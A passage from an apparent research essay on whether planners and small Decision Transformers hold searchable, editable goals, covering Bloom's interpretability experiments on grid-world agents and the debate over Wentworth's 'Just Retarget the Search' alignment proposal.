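The mathematics is right, but any distribution q that gives no probability to plans that have zero probability under the prior p maximizes the same kind of objective if the utility is defined as log q(τ) − log p(τ). So even a broken planner that ignores every request passes this test. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that describing a system as goal-directed shows only how well a formal model fits it. The paper distinguishes definitions based on behavior from those based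 on mechanism.

The utility also changes with the data in a way that an ordinary scoring function doesn't. Suppose the delivery robot's user requests a return of at least 4. With the prior included, the utility of the honest plan C exceeds that of plan D by log 9, or 2.2. If earlier robots had used the scanner trick 60% of the time instead of 1%, with C still at 9%, D would be ahead by 1.9, even though the request and the measured returns would be the same.

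A defender of the objection could keep the prior in the penalty, where it doesn't affect the utility of a complete plan. It would still affect the utility of a single action. In the mountain race, the ridge has a utility of log 0.5 and the forest log 0.75. If the recorded runners had taken the safe branch on the ridge 90% of the time, the ridge's utility would be log 0.9, making it the better choice. The length of a route, by contrast, doesn't depend on who has taken it. A learned value function is an intermediate case, because it can reflect the behavior in its training data.

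For retargeting, it matters more that the generator doesn't have to represent this utility. A network can output actions in the right proportions without computing log p(E | τ), in which case it has no stored utility to find and replace. The objection is stronger against reward guidance, where the planner computes a separate function and follows its gradient.

### Inside small Decision Transformers

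Whether a particular network represents a goal or a search is partly an empirical question. Bloom's grid-world model is a very simple transformer with one layer and two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current state and the requested return. It goes to the goal square when the requested return is 0.9, but when the requested return is 0 it avoids the goal, the walls and the obstacles until time runs out.

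Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value and watched which behavior disappeared:

- Without the first head, the model entered the goal square from above at a request of −1, although doing so earns a positive reward.
- Without the second head, it hit obstacles at a request of 0.9.
- Without the layer that follows the heads, it moved toward the goal from the left at a request of −1.

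The second head's mechanism is fairly clear. When it attends to the requested return, it adds a push toward "forward" that grows with the request. When something is in front of the agent, the head attends to the state instead, which removes that push and adds one in the opposite direction. Low attention to the return can therefore be part of how a model uses it, which is another reason to be cautious about the small attention weights that Tanaka and colleagues found.

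Wall avoidance arises even earlier, before information about the requested return can reach the state. By Bloom's rough calculation, a wall directly ahead contributes −3.2 to the preference for moving forward over turning right, while an obstacle contributes +0.1 and the goal +1.4. That explains why requesting a return of −1 doesn't make the agent walk into walls. Bloom traced these numbers to an arbitrary coding of objects and colors, but later got mostly similar results with a better coding.

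The model therefore seems to have learned rules for choosing an action based on the requested return and a feature of the state. Nothing in the analysis suggests that it compares plans. But a one-layer network that receives a single time step can do little search, and the task hardly requires any. Bloom presented the work as a proof of concept and hoped to find something closer to search in harder tasks such as mazes.

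A larger model, MemoryDT, has three layers and a context of nine time steps. In its task, the agent sees a ball or a key at the start, walks down a corridor and should then go to the matching object. In Bloom (2023), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, the agent went to the matching object when the requested return was 0.9 and to the other object when it was 0. Changing the requested return also greatly altered one head's attention pattern.

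When the model was off its usual route, a request of 0 made its choices much more random and gave some probability to useless actions such as "drop". Two thirds of its 24,000 training episodes came from a deliberately noisy version of the original agent, which presumably failed more often. A low request therefore seems to affect which agent the model imitates as well as which object it approaches. Bloom planned to edit the network so that it would always perform well, or would respond to the request only when the first object was a key, but had not yet worked out the circuits involved.

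Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, came closer to retargeting. They found a direction in the model's input representation that separates keys from balls wherever the first object might appear. Adding two false objects of the opposite kind to the first observation usually shifted the choice between left and right by 80% to 90% as much as actually swapping the object. Changing the representation along this direction had similar effects and often reversed the choice, though not for one arrangement of the objects at a high requested return.

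This is good evidence that researchers can find and edit the information that specifies a goal, but weak evidence of search. A lookup table with eight entries, one for each combination of two first objects, two arrangements and two requested returns, would respond to the same edit. Bloom and Bailey left for future work how the model uses the requested return, though there are unpublished signs that it sorts returns into discrete ranges.

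More recent work on larger tasks has mostly examined attention. Wang and colleagues averaged attention weights over 1,000 steps of simulated robot control. The Decision Transformer's attention was scattered over its history, while attention in their version without the redundant returns was concentrated on neighboring steps. They suggest that the redundant inputs interfered with learning. Attention patterns show where a network takes information from, but they can't show whether it compares alternative plans.

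### The dispute over "Just Retarget the Search"

Wentworth's interest in these questions comes from an alignment proposal called "Just Retarget the Search". If a trained system contains a general-purpose search, and its internal concepts include the target its developers intend, the developers could find where the search's goal is stored and write the intended target there. Wentworth expects training to produce such a search because one general procedure takes fewer parameters than many special ones. Ivan Vendrov doubted this argument in 2022 because developers could shrink large models only about twofold before performance collapsed. Even so, Wentworth's account of general-purpose heuristics made Vendrov more inclined to expect search inside trained systems.

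In the comments on the proposal, one critic argued that internal search is a very specific guess about how intelligence works, and that training favors efficiency, while search is inefficient compared with learned heuristics. In the critic's view, a system might compare ten plans or a million, but most of the work would be in generating good candidates, and replacing the goal wouldn't change how it generates them. Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything, and that heuristics mostly carry over between goals. Another commenter gave a chess engine as a counterexample. If its goal changed from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for judging a position and its tables of solved endgames would lose most of their value.

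Wentworth and the critic disagreed less once they described the architecture. Wentworth imagined a search routine that the system calls repeatedly with new subgoals, and proposed changing only the outermost goal. The critic agreed that this design was possible but still expected trained systems to be tuned to their training domains and to use search only in a minor role.

The critic's description is almost literally true of planners that generate plans and then select among them. A developer can replace the function that picks the best of 50 plans, but if a plan has a prior probability of one in a million, the planner will still choose it in fewer than one in 20,000 attempts. Gradient guidance can shift the candidates, and a tree search built around the generator can call it with new subgoals. In both cases the goal is stored outside the network, so a developer can replace it without interpretability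 research.
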